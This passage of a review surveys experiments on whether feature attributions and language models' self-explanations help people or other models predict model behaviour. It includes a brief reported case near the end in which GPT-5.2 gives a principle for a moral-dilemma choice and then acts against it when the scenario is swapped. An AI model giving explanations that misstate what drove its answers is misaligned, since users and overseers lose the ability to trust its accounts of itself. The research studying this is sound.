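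Some of this disagreement arises because the methods measure different things. Krishna and colleagues found that, on records of criminal defendants, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and Gradient × Input agreed with integrated gradients, but the two pairs disagreed with each other. Picard and colleagues' proof for linear models groups the four methods the same way. The first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions. Both kinds of score can be correct for the same output, so a disagreement between them doesn't show that either method has failed.

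Practitioners don't seem to have a good way to handle such conflicts. Krishna and colleagues asked people how they choose between conflicting explanations. In 86% of the answers, people either described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know.

### Comparing correctness scores with people's accuracy

Colin and colleagues found little sign that Deletion scores indicate which maps help people, though even an imperfect correctness score could do so. Two other experiments with photographs had similar results.

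In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 laypeople whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Everyone saw the network's label and its confidence, and some also saw a heatmap. The researchers scored how well each heatmap overlapped a box around the object, using three measures. The correlations between these scores and people's accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22 for Grad-CAM maps of everyday images, and between −0.12 and 0.07 for Grad-CAM maps of dog breeds and for another method on both kinds of image.

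People were often right even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see what was in the photograph. On everyday images, they were right 72.4% of the time without a heatmap, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, and 72.1% with a heatmap from a separate object-finding program that didn't use the classifier. Heatmaps made so little difference in this task that their correctness could hardly matter. The task also asked people to judge the network's answer rather than predict it, and overlap with an object is a doubtful measure of a heatmap's correctness.

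*What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a prediction test. About 170 graduates in computing fields each saw maps from one of three methods. For each of 12 image categories, they studied three pictures with their maps, then estimated what share of the category the network classifies correctly and predicted which of six new pictures it would get right. The table also gives each method's score on three measures of correctness. Monotonicity, like Insertion, restores pixels to an image, but it measures how closely the network's score follows the values in the map.

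| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backprop | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy | 18 points | 20 points | 21 points |
| Wrong predictions about new pictures | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.127 | 0.069 | 0.128 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.901 | 0.850 | 0.874 |
| Monotonicity (higher is better) | 0.734 | 0.830 | 0.486 |

People with Grad-CAM did best, but they were significantly better than people with Guided Backprop only at estimating accuracy. Guided Backprop scored best on two of the three correctness measures, although it was the method that failed Adebayo and colleagues' test. Within each group, the link between correctness and people's estimates was inconsistent. Among people with LIME, estimates were better for maps with better Deletion scores but worse for maps with better Insertion scores.

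These associations are weak evidence in either direction. The analysis covered only 12 categories and did not account for some being harder to judge for unrelated reasons. Kares and colleagues also acknowledge that the methods looked different. Grad-CAM maps appeared over a clearly visible photograph, LIME maps over a faint one, and Guided Backprop maps without one. This may have made Grad-CAM easier to use, regardless of how correct its maps were.

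### An experiment that set correctness exactly

Baer and colleagues invented both their data and their simulated AI. They drew curves of 200 points that wandered up and down at random, and added either a peak or a valley 30 points wide at a random place in each. The simulated AI put curves with an added peak in class A and those with an added valley in class B. The random wandering also produced peaks and valleys of similar size, so people could not easily tell which one had been added without help.

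That help was a heatmap over each curve. In the fully correct version, it highlighted the 30 points that decided the class. For the less correct versions, the researchers slid the highlight sideways until only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered those points. The heatmaps otherwise looked the same, with some noise added to make them resemble real attributions. They showed where to look but not whether the AI had found a peak or a valley there, so they did not give away the answer.

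The 200 participants all had at least a bachelor's degree, and each saw heatmaps at one level of correctness. They predicted which class the AI would assign to each of 20 training curves, learning the AI's answer after each one, and then did the same for 20 test curves without feedback. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Afterwards, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

| Correctness of heatmaps | People | Mean accuracy | Named the right pattern |
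|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51 | 69.0% | 14 |
| 85% | 51 | 62.5% | 17 |
| 70% | 50 | 54.4% | 4 |
| 55% | 48 | 52.5% | 2 |

Accuracy was 14.6 points lower at 70% correctness than at 100% (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 22.2 points), and it was also significantly lower at 70% than at 85%. It did not drop significantly between 70% and 55%, and the researchers could rule out a drop of ten points or more. The comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive, with an estimated drop of 6.6 points and an interval from a gain of 1.7 points to a drop of 14.8.

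Baer and colleagues interpret this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which further errors make little difference. But the leveling off below 70% is weak evidence for a threshold, because people with 70% correct heatmaps were already close to guessing and their accuracy had little room to fall. Above 70%, the two estimated losses of 6.6 and 8.1 points are compatible with a steady decline. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people tolerate small errors. Small errors matter most in practice, because the differences between real attribution methods may be about that size.

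Less correct heatmaps mainly reduced the number of people who predicted well. While 23 of the 51 people with fully correct heatmaps reached 80% accuracy, nobody with 70% or 55% correct heatmaps scored above 75%. Yet a 70% correct heatmap still covered 21 of the 30 points that mattered, so someone who already knew the rule could probably have applied it to many of these curves. The misplaced highlights may therefore have lowered accuracy mainly by preventing people from discovering the rule. Researchers could test this by training people on correct heatmaps and testing them on ones with misplaced highlights.

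With heatmaps that were 85% correct, people named the right pattern about as often as with fully correct ones, but they had more trouble using it. Eight of the 17 who named it reached 80% accuracy, compared with 12 of the 14 who named it with fully correct heatmaps.

The experiment used no real model or attribution method. Real attributions may be wrong in other ways, such as scattering high scores over irrelevant features, and real models usually follow more complicated rules. The simulated AI was also never wrong, so a heatmap that was correct about the AI was also correct about the task. Because every participant saw a heatmap, the experiment can't show whether poor heatmaps are merely unhelpful or worse than none.

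Even so, low correctness can't fully explain poor predictions, because many people who saw perfect heatmaps also predicted poorly. That group averaged 69%, but some people did very well and the other 28 must have averaged 60% or less. All of them had the same correct information about where to look and the same feedback on 20 examples. When asked what the AI used, 31 of the 51 named something other than what it actually used, such as the curve's overall trend or the position of the highlight. Six people mentioned only the heatmap and not the curve underneath, so they may have been trying to predict the AI from the colours alone.

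## How people read attribution scores

Many people in Baer and colleagues' experiment predicted poorly even with perfect heatmaps, so they must have failed to use some of the information in them. To measure how much information people miss, researchers can give the same scores to a computer program and see how well it predicts.

### Programs that stand in for people

Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) call such tests SimEvals in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*. They train a machine-learning program to predict another model's output for cases from a data table. For each case, the program receives the values in the columns and an explanation of the model's output (with LIME, one score per column). They then test the program on new cases, again with explanations.

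They tried this on three tasks: forward simulation, a simple form of counterfactual simulation, and detecting errors in a model's training data. The counterfactual task was to predict whether the model's output would rise if one feature increased. The table compares the programs with people on forward and counterfactual simulation.

| | Program, 16 training cases | Program, 1,000 training cases | People |
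|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, LIME | 94.2% | 100% | 81.9% |
| Forward, no explanation | 82.3% | 88.7% | 70.7% |
| Counterfactual, LIME | 94.5% | 99.7% | 69.4% |
| Counterfactual, SHAP | 52.5% | 64.9% | 41.4% |
| Counterfactual, no explanation | 55.6% | 60.3% | 48.6% |

The forward comparison exaggerates how far people fall short of the program. Its human figures come from Hase and Bansal's test with income records, where people had no explanations for the new cases in the forward test. The program had the LIME scores for every test case, and those scores can reveal the answer. The human figures also combine results from forward and counterfactual simulation. In the CoAX experiment, people who could see the LIME scores for the test cases predicted 86% of the outputs on income records, which is probably a fairer comparison with the program's 94% to 100%.

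The counterfactual comparison is fairer, because Chen, Johnson and colleagues gave people the same material as the program. They assigned 20 online workers to each kind of explanation. The workers answered 15 practice questions, with feedback after every five, and then 15 test questions. A LIME score approximates the slope of the output, so its sign is nearly enough to answer the question. The program had learned this after four examples and was already right 93% of the time. Many of the workers given LIME scores learned it too, but others never did, and the group averaged 69%. People with SHAP scores did no better than those without explanations.

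A program's success shows that the scores contain enough information, but not that people will use it. The program uses every number and makes no memory or arithmetic errors. Chen, Johnson and colleagues warn against treating its accuracy as a measure of how useful an explanation is to people, and they propose SimEvals only for choosing which explanations to test on people. A program's failure is more informative, because if it can't find the answer after 1,000 examples, people probably won't either, unless they have knowledge of the subject that the program lacks.

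*A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) compared the programs used in SimEvals with professional analysts who decide whether online purchases are fraudulent. In an earlier experiment, LIME and two other attribution methods had not improved the analysts' decisions, and they didn't clearly improve the programs' decisions either. This agreement is weak support for SimEvals, because the samples were small enough for both tests to miss a real benefit. The programs also predicted an analyst's decision on a particular purchase no better than the fraud model's own score did. Martin and colleagues suggest that programs and analysts may decide differently because analysts know things about fraud that aren't in the data and don't have time to study all 112 features of each purchase.

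Researchers can also build human limits into simulated users. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) made explicit assumptions about how their simulated users learn and remember. Simulated users with little capacity for mental effort made less use of complex attributions, and real users showed the same trend. The simulations best matched the people who performed best, so even these simulated users seem closer to careful readers than to typical ones.

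### Choosing a strategy and remembering the numbers

Before their large experiment on wines and mushrooms, Rawshan and colleagues asked 24 students to think aloud while predicting a neural network's outputs from a linear model's weights or a decision tree. These explanations are global, meaning they describe the network's overall behavior rather than a single prediction, so the students had an easier job than readers of LIME or SHAP.

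Some students multiplied each weight by the feature's value and added up the results, usually rounding the numbers and skipping small terms. Others did no arithmetic but remembered which features counted for each class and judged by eye whether the values were high or low. With the tree, students followed the branches.

When participants had to change a feature to flip the output, some worked backwards from the total to calculate the change. Others adjusted a feature they remembered as powerful until the change felt large enough, or pushed a value past one of the decision tree's thresholds. Some repeated a change they had made before, such as increasing a wine's alcohol content, although it might not work for the new case.

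The researchers then built CoXAM, a computer model of a person who chooses among these strategies. In CoXAM, whether someone can recall a weight depends on its activation:

$$A=\ln\Bigl(\sum_j t_j^{-0.5}\Bigr)-m+\varepsilon$$

Here $t_j$ is the time since the person's $j$-th use of the weight, $m$ is the number of mismatches between the stored memory and what the person is trying to recall, and $\varepsilon$ is random noise. The person remembers the weight if $A$ is above a threshold. Without mismatches or noise, a weight that someone used once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln 0.1, or −2.3. If they also used it 4 seconds ago, the activation is ln 0.6, or −0.5.

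Adding up contributions is harder when they point in different directions. CoXAM measures the strength of the evidence by dividing the size of the total by the sum of the separate sizes:

$$e=\frac{\bigl|\sum_i w_ix_i\bigr|}{\sum_i|w_ix_i|}$$

Contributions of +6, −25 and −9 sum to −28, and their absolute values sum to 40, so the size of the net contribution relative to the total is 28/40, or 0.7. For contributions of +17, −14 and −9, the ratio is only 6/40, or 0.15, and someone who rounds them could easily get the wrong sign for the sum. The simulated person weighs the expected accuracy of each strategy against the time it takes.

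In the simulation, rough arithmetic correctly predicted 48% of the outputs for wines, no better than guessing, while judging by eye correctly predicted 73%. For mushrooms, arithmetic did better, with 63% against 53% for judging by eye. Rawshan and colleagues attribute the reversal to the larger numbers in the wine data, which make mental sums harder. CoXAM reproduced people's average accuracy in forward simulation with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points, but the researchers had fitted it to the same people's answers. The figures for each strategy are therefore estimates from a model, and nobody has compared groups of people who were taught different strategies.

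The large experiment provides direct evidence about memory. When the decision tree disappeared from the screen, accuracy fell from 79% to 64% for mushrooms and from 75% to 64% for wines. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that weights are easier to memorize, but it may also be that people had never used the exact numbers. The mushroom results fit the second explanation, because people got only 66% right even with the weights visible.

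These averages leave out the people who struggled most. Although 340 people took part, another 300 recruits could not because they failed a short comprehension check.

### Reading more into scores than they state

People also draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed 200 people in the UK four kinds of explanation for a model that estimates the risk of a disease. For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". The explanation settled only one of the statements, so the right answer for the other was "cannot infer".

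One explanation was a bar chart of how important each of seven measurements was to the model overall. Unlike most attribution scores for a single output, the bars had no positive or negative signs. When a statement was about something the chart showed, such as which measurement mattered most, 68% of people judged it correctly. The chart didn't show whether raising someone's body mass index and insulin would raise the predicted risk, but the paper's regression estimates imply that only about 20% answered "cannot infer", fewer than expected from random guessing among the three answers. People who judged more of the supported statements correctly were not significantly better at spotting the unsupported ones, and those who over-read the chart were more confident than those who didn't.

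The format of the test probably made the problem look worse. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but people chose it less than twice on average. Some may have assumed every question had a definite answer. Others may have used what they already knew about diabetes, and could have been right about the model even though the chart didn't support their conclusion.

People make a similar mistake with charts that show signed scores. Collaris and colleagues showed people the SHAP scores for a house's estimated price and asked what would happen to the estimate if one of the features increased. About 91% expected it to rise or fall, although SHAP scores alone aren't enough to tell what would happen. The researchers suspect that many people relied on common sense, for instance that more crime lowers a house's price. Counterfactual simulation requires this kind of inference,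 and the workers who tried it with SHAP scores in the SimEvals research did no better than guessing.

### The form of the chart

Collaris and colleagues mainly set out to compare three ways of drawing SHAP scores. A bar chart gives each feature its own bar, pointing right or left. A waterfall plot starts at the average output and places the bars end to end until they reach the output for this house. A force plot puts all the bars in one horizontal strip, with the positive and negative bars pointing toward each other.

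In the first experiment, 267 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, each used two of the three charts and answered nine questions per chart. The table shows the accuracy of a typical participant, calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Question | Bar chart | Waterfall plot | Force plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which features matter most? | 87% | 88% | 77% |
| In which direction does a feature count? | 44% | 47% | 44% |
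| What do several features add up to? | 49% | 56% | 40% |

The waterfall plot shows how the scores add up, but people did not do significantly better with it than with the bar chart, either overall or on questions about adding. They did worse with the force plot, mostly when they saw it first. Those who had already used another chart did about as well with the force plot as with the others. People scored low on questions about direction partly because these included the one about increasing a feature.

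The researchers suspected that awkward design choices were to blame, so they tested new versions on another 279 people. The new waterfall plot ran from top to bottom, and the new force plot put positive scores on the right. Neither change notably improved results. Across all 546 participants, people who said they knew more about AI did slightly worse.

Results differed much more between questions than between charts. A better chart may therefore help people find the largest score without helping them work out what it implies. The experiments tested only how well people read the charts, so they don't show whether any of the three charts helps people predict the price of another house.

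### Expectations about the task

People rarely approach a model without expectations, though in theory they could predict what it will do without any. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) imagine an alien who knows no human language and sees a model sort articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien can learn that the model associates this string of symbols with the sports category, but can't tell whether the article is about sports.

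The paper proves a general version of this point about what a perfectly rational reader could learn from an explanation. Software computes the explanation from the model alone, so once readers know the model's output, the explanation adds no information about the true answer. They need their own knowledge of the subject to see that the model has made a mistake. Before they know the output, however, the explanation can help them predict it, even if they know nothing about the subject.

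Readers use what they already know, whether or not it helps. Chen, Feng and colleagues ran experiments with a simulated AI and disguised the data for some participants so that their intuitions were useless. Those participants agreed with the AI's outputs more often than the others did. Participants were also more likely to agree when the explanation fitted their intuitions. Agreeing with an output is different from predicting it, but relying on intuition would also mislead anyone trying to predict a model that uses surprising evidence.

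Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022), in *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, turned this idea into a formula. They propose that people expect an AI to classify a picture as they would themselves, and then compare its saliency map with the map they would have drawn. If $x$ is the picture, $e$ the map and $c$ a possible label, a person's belief that the AI chose $c$ is

$$P(c\mid e,x)=\frac{p(e\mid c,x)\,P(c\mid x)}{\sum_{c'}p(e\mid c',x)\,P(c'\mid x)}$$

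The term $P(c\mid x)$ is the person's expectation before seeing the map. The term $p(e\mid c,x)$ increases as the map more closely resembles the one they would draw to justify $c$. Suppose someone is 73% sure that the AI labelled a picture "toaster" and gives "quill" the other 27%. If the map is four times as likely under "quill" as under "toaster", their belief in "quill" rises to (4 × 0.27)/(4 × 0.27 + 0.73), or about 60%.

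To test the theory, the researchers showed people 89 pictures and asked which of two labels, one of them correct, a network had chosen for each. One group of 41 people saw no maps, and another group of 46 saw a map for each picture. Separate groups marked the areas they thought would justify each label. People without maps expected the network to be right 73% of the time, but it labeled only 30 of the 89 pictures (34%) correctly.

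Maps raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points when the network was wrong and lowered it by about three when the network was right. They reduced accuracy on 33 of the pictures. The theory predicts this pattern. A strange map leads people to suspect that the network has made a mistake, but this suspicion is wrong when the network has reached the right label from strange evidence.

The theory's predictions correlated at 0.86 with people's accuracy across the pictures. Part of that correlation comes from the expectations people had without maps, which the researchers measured and included in the formula. Adding the maps still improved the predictions significantly. People could see the maps during the test, so the experiment shows how they interpret a map of the picture in front of them rather than what they learn about the network for later use.

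### What training and better presentation could repair

Poor choice of strategy looks like the easiest problem to fix. Rawshan and colleagues suggest tutorials that teach the strategy best suited to the data, and explanations with fewer features. A tutorial would be worth trying with the online workers who saw LIME scores, because they only needed to look at the sign. Some worked this out from 15 practice questions, and the rest might have learned it from a sentence of instruction.

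Information should also help correct mistaken expectations. In their experiment, Yang and colleagues did not warn participants that the network was wrong about two-thirds of the pictures. A participant who knew this could have scored 66% by always choosing the incorrect label, without looking at any maps. Chen, Feng and colleagues propose adding error rates to explanations, for example by stating how often a detector of fake hotel reviews is right when "Chicago" is an important word.

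Over-reading may be harder to correct. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits beside it and adding other explanations to fill the gaps, but they tested neither remedy. In their data, people with more education were somewhat better at noticing what was missing, while a technical background made no significant difference. A warning may stop people from drawing a false conclusion, but it doesn't give them the missing information. With SHAP scores and 1,000 training examples, the program in the counterfactual test reached only 65%, compared with 60% without any explanation. Better teaching is unlikely to help people make much better predictions from those scores. They would need a different explanation or a chance to run the model on the changed input.

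## Prediction tests with language models

A language model can explain its answers in words. Researchers can compare such a self-explanation with a feature attribution by checking which is more helpful for predicting the model's other answers. The attribution is harder to produce because LIME, SHAP and similar methods need a single number to divide among the features, and a language model's output is text.

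### Attribution for text that a model writes

A language model generates its output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the prompt and the earlier output tokens. One option is to compute separate attribution scores for each output token. The software in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (2026) does this and draws the scores as a heatmap. A 500-token prompt and a 200-token answer would give 100,000 scores, too many for a person to read, so the software uses another language model to describe the main patterns in prose.

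Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, reduce the whole answer to one number instead. If they have access to the model's probabilities, they use the average log probability of the original answer. For an answer with tokens $y_1,\dots,y_\ell$ and a prompt $x$, this is

$$S(x)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x)$$

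The simplest version of the MExGen method removes a sentence from the prompt and scores it by how far $S$ falls. Suppose a model answers a question about a passage with "Arthur Woolf" and gives each word a probability of 0.9. The average log probability is −0.11. If removing one sentence lowers both probabilities to 0.1, the average falls to −2.30, and the sentence scores 2.2.

When a company lets users see only the text a model writes, MExGen has the model answer again without the sentence being scored and measures how similar the new answer is to the old one. Different similarity measures can rank the same sentences differently. Monteiro Paes and colleagues showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners, and significantly more of them thought the scores from a similarity measure were more faithful than thought the scores from the model's own probabilities were. The survey did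 not test whether anyone could predict what the model would do.

Meaning in text is also spread over phrases and sentences, so a score for one word may not be very informative. MExGen therefore scores whole sentences first and can then divide the most important ones into phrases or words. This saves computing time, since LIME normally needs thousands of altered copies of each input, and running a large language model on all of them is slow.

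Attribution scores are also harder to use when a model reasons before answering. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) treats the model's written reasoning as part of the input to its final answer, so the scores may show that the answer depended on a sentence in that reasoning without showing which part of the user's prompt led to the sentence.

### An early test with lists of words

In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) tested whether attributions help predict the answers of two small language models. They wrote yes-or-no questions without an agreed answer, on 12 topics such as hiring and moral dilemmas. A larger model, GPT-4, received ten similar questions with the probability that the small model had given to "yes", and then estimated this probability for a new question. In some versions, each example also came with an explanation. Two kinds of explanation were attributions,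 one from integrated gradients and one from attention weights. GPT-4 received these as a list of the 25 tokens with the largest scores.

The attributions made almost no difference to prediction error. For one model, the average error was 0.10 with or without them. For the other, it was 0.08 without explanations, 0.08 with attention and 0.09 with integrated gradients. Error was measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. An error of 0.10 is about the same as estimating 50% when the true figure is 72%. Self-explanations and examples of similar questions with different answers did not reliably help either.

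GPT-4 could use a good explanation. When the researchers replaced the language model with a simple formula and gave GPT-4 the formula's weights, the error fell from 0.54 to 0.16. The lists of tokens probably failed because they left out too much useful information, such as how the words worked together.

### Naming a sentence or a word

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (June 2026), Pingjun Hong and Benjamin Roth compared attributions with self-explanations in a counterfactual simulation test. They used Wikipedia passages that each came with several questions, and drew 1,204 pairs of questions about the same passage. Some questions closely resembled answerable ones but had no answer in the passage. Three open models with seven to eight billion parameters (Llama, Mistral and Qwen) answered both questions in each pair, or replied that the passage gave no answer.

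Another language model, GPT-5 mini, predicted the tested model's answer to the second question, first without and then with an explanation of the first answer. For the attributions, MExGen found the most influential sentence or word in the passage, and a fixed template turned this result into a statement that the tested model mainly relied on that sentence or word. The table shows how many percentage points each explanation added to the share of predictions that exactly matched the tested model's answer.

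| Explanation of the first answer | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentence, quoted in full | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| Top sentence and its top word | +8.9 | +8.1 | +8.8 |
| Top word alone | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Attribution rewritten by a language model | +1.7 | +2.2 | +2.4 |
| Model's justification, written after answering | +3.2 | +2.8 | +4.5 |
| Model's step-by-step reasoning, written before answering | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

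Single words didn't help because they carry too little information. If the model answered "Arthur Woolf" when asked who patented an engine, learning that "Arthur" was the most important word reveals almost nothing about its next answer. The most important sentence helped much more, and step-by-step reasoning helped most. But these gains may not come from knowledge of the model.

### Knowledge of the passage or knowledge of the model

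GPT-5 mini, the predictor, apparently did not receive the passage. According to the paper's general description of the test, the predictor receives the original input, which would include the passage, but the instructions reproduced in the paper contain only the two questions, the first answer and the explanation. Without an explanation, the predictor had to guess what was in the passage, while an explanation that quoted a sentence gave it part of the text.

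In one example, the second question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without an explanation, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would answer 1890. The model's reasoning about the first question included the fact that the passage described only an Office of Western Medicine. Given this reasoning, GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would find no answer. Anyone who had read the passage could have predicted this without knowing anything about the model.

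Hong and Roth tested whether any sentence from the passage would help as much. For Llama, quoting a random sentence added an average of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for the top sentence. They conclude that the gain comes from choosing the right sentence, not just from showing more text. But the top sentence could still be more useful because of what it says about the subject. It usually contains the answer to the first question, and two questions about one passage may often concern the same sentence, especially when one imitates the other. A stricter comparison would let the predictor read the whole passage from the start.

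The rewritten attributions also suggest that the passage's text matters. At about 31 words, they were almost as long as the quoted sentences, which had 36 or 37, but they added only about two points. A rewrite tends to keep the fact that answered the first question and drop the rest of the sentence, which may contain the answer to the second.

Knowledge of the passage can't explain everything. Adding the top word to the quoted sentence cut the gain for Llama from 16.9 points to 8.9, although the predictor, GPT-5 mini, was still given the same sentence. GPT-5 mini seems to have been sensitive to the explanation's wording. The size of the gain also depends on the predictor. When DeepSeek-R1 replaced GPT-5 mini as the predictor for Llama, the top sentence added only 3.9 points, while step-by-step reasoning still added 17.9.

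In another experiment, Hong and Roth trained a smaller language model to imitate each of the three models, either from their answers alone or from answers with explanations. The imitator could read the passage for every test question, so explanations could not help by revealing the text. Adding attributions from the fixed templates to the training data changed its accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.2 points. Adding step-by-step reasoning raised its accuracy by 15.3 points for Llama and 3.3 for Mistral. These results fit the idea that the top sentence had helped mainly by revealing part of the passage, although learning from explanations during training is different from reading one before a prediction.

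The researchers also tested whether step-by-step reasoning transfers between models by having GPT-5 mini predict one model's answers after reading another model's reasoning. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's answers by 24.0 points, and Qwen's reasoning improved them by 22.8. On average, 87% to 94% of the gain remained when the reasoning came from a different model.

So most of the gain was not specific to the model. Some of it surely came from knowing the passage. The rest may have come partly from knowing habits that all three models share, such as when they decline to answer. That would still count as knowledge of the model, even though the predictor could have learned it from another one.

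### When the predictor can see the whole input

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested self-explanations on questions made from records in seven datasets, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether a person earns more than $50,000. Each of their 7,000 pairs of questions used two real records that differed in at most two features. The predictor saw both records in full.

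They tested 18 models, including some of the strongest available in early 2026, such as GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Five language models made the predictions, and some of these were also among the 18. Because accuracy was already high without explanations, the researchers measured what share of the errors the explanations removed. If $A_0$ is accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ is accuracy with them, this share is

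$$\text{normalized gain}=\frac{A_1-A_0}{1-A_0}$$

For example, raising accuracy from 80% to 86% removes 6 of the 20 points of error, a normalized gain of 30%. Self-explanations raised accuracy for every model, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, with normalized gains of 11% to 37%.

A language model may give different answers to the same question, so no explanation could have removed all the errors. For one of the models, Qwen3-32B, the researchers estimated that even a predictor who knew its most likely answer to every question would reach a normalized gain of only 78%.

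They also replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The table shows normalized gains, averaged over three models in each family.

| Family | Model's own explanation | Another family's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

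Mayne and colleagues interpret the difference as evidence that models have privileged knowledge of themselves. The advantage is small but consistent across all five families. About nine-tenths of the gain remained when the explanation came from another family, much as in Hong and Roth's transfer test. In Mayne and colleagues' test, the predictor already had the full records, so the shared part of the gain can't come from text hidden from it. It may come from reasons that most capable models would use, such as a patient's age in a question about heart disease.

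Among the ten models for which the paper gives figures, between 6% and 15% of self-explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course and killing four men, or swerving and killing four women. It stayed on course and gave as its reason a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved, although its explanation implied that it would stay on course again.

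*Did the Model Use That?* (2026) found similar limits when the task was to predict whether a suggestion in the prompt had influenced a model's answer. Predictions were scored on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A simple classifier given only the question and the suggested answer scored 0.78, and adding the model's own statement about the suggestion's influence raised the score to 0.87. When the classifier was also given whether the suggestion was correct, it scored 0.91 without the statement, and adding the statement raised the score by only 0.03. Other information could therefore supply much of what the model reported, although users often won't know whether a suggestion is correct.

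### People and language models in the same test

Hong and Roth's *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* describes an experiment from January 2026 in which 28 volunteers, all students in higher education, predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Each volunteer saw a question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. Later they saw the same material with GPT-4's explanation and predicted again.

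Accuracy rose from 61% to 63%, which is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. The paper reports no significance test for this difference, and some of the improvement could have come from seeing the questions twice. Confidence rose much more, from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale.

People had the most trouble when the second question changed an assumption behind the first. In one example, the first question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, and GPT-4 answered no. The second asked the same about Oscars modified to match the size, shape and weight of bowling pins. On questions of this type, people were right 36% of the time without explanations and 40% with them, both below the 50% expected from guessing. Some commented that the explanation did not address the changed condition.

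The language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1 did the same task on a larger set of questions and seemed to benefit from explanations far more than people did. Explanations raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and GPT-4.1's by about 15. But the language models could decline to guess, which counted as a wrong answer, whereas people had to answer every time.

This rule accounts for much of the difference. In one typical comparison, GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers to questions that GPT-4 had written. Explanations raised its overall accuracy from 48% to 81%. The share of questions on which it guessed rose from 57% to 91%, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 84% to 88%. If it had tossed a coin whenever it made no guess, the overall gain would have been about 16 points instead of 33. That would still be a substantial benefit, but most of the 33-point gain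 came from GPT-3.5 guessing more often.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Researchers use language models as predictors because they are cheap and fast. They can also resemble human readers more closely than the programs in the SimEvals research do, since they can work from written instructions and a few examples. But they may use the information in ways that people don't.

When the volunteers and the language models tried to predict the same answers, they agreed about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The language models in this test were therefore a poor guide to what a particular person would predict.

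Language models standing in for people may be better at ranking kinds of explanation than at predicting individual answers. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) had seven language models repeat a human experiment and found that they could reproduce most of its conclusions, though some models agreed with people more than others did. In *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) tested 14 language models on adapted versions of five human experiments. The models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.65 with people's, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

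Several of those experiments compared only three conditions, so a random order would exactly match the human ranking one time in six. The agreement is encouraging but not very precise. The language models were also less suitable for sorting short texts into categories, because they did so well without explanations that there was little room for improvement.

Kenny and colleagues give a useful condition for when a stand-in can be trusted. Let $\mu_i$ be people's average score with explanation $i$, and $\epsilon_i$ the amount by which the language model's average differs from it. The language model is certain to rank explanations $i$ and $j$ in the same order as people do if

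$$|\epsilon_i-\epsilon_j|<|\mu_i-\mu_j|$$

A language model that always scores 20 points higher than people would still rank explanations correctly, because its error is the same for each one. The ranking may be wrong if some explanations help the language model more than they help people. If people score 61% without an explanation and 63% with one, the language model's errors in those two cases must differ by less than two points to guarantee the right order. Attributions have often made only a small difference to people's predictions, so this requirement will be hard to meet in the cases researchers most want to settle. Even if the order is right, the language model may greatly overestimate how much an explanation helps.

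To check their results, Mills and colleagues had ten people predict what one of the two small models would do, using 1,848 prompts like those GPT-4 had received. No explanation clearly improved people's predictions overall, which matches the GPT-4 results. But on questions about hiring, lists based on attention weights helped people and not GPT-4. GPT-4 was more accurate than people on almost all the topics, so an explanation that doesn't help a language model could still help someone who is worse at learning from examples.

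That test used a model with three billion parameters, which was far less capable than today's leading models, so it is weak evidence about what people could learn from attributions for current ones. *ConSim* (2025), which used language models to test concept-based explanations, treats such results as a reason to invest in human studies, not a replacement for them. For attributions, a useful human study would let everyone read the full passage and see the model's first answer. Some people would also see the sentence that the attribution ranked highest for that model, while others would see the highest-ranked sentence for a different model that gave the same answer. If the first group predicted the model's behavior better, they would have learned something specific to that model from the attribution.

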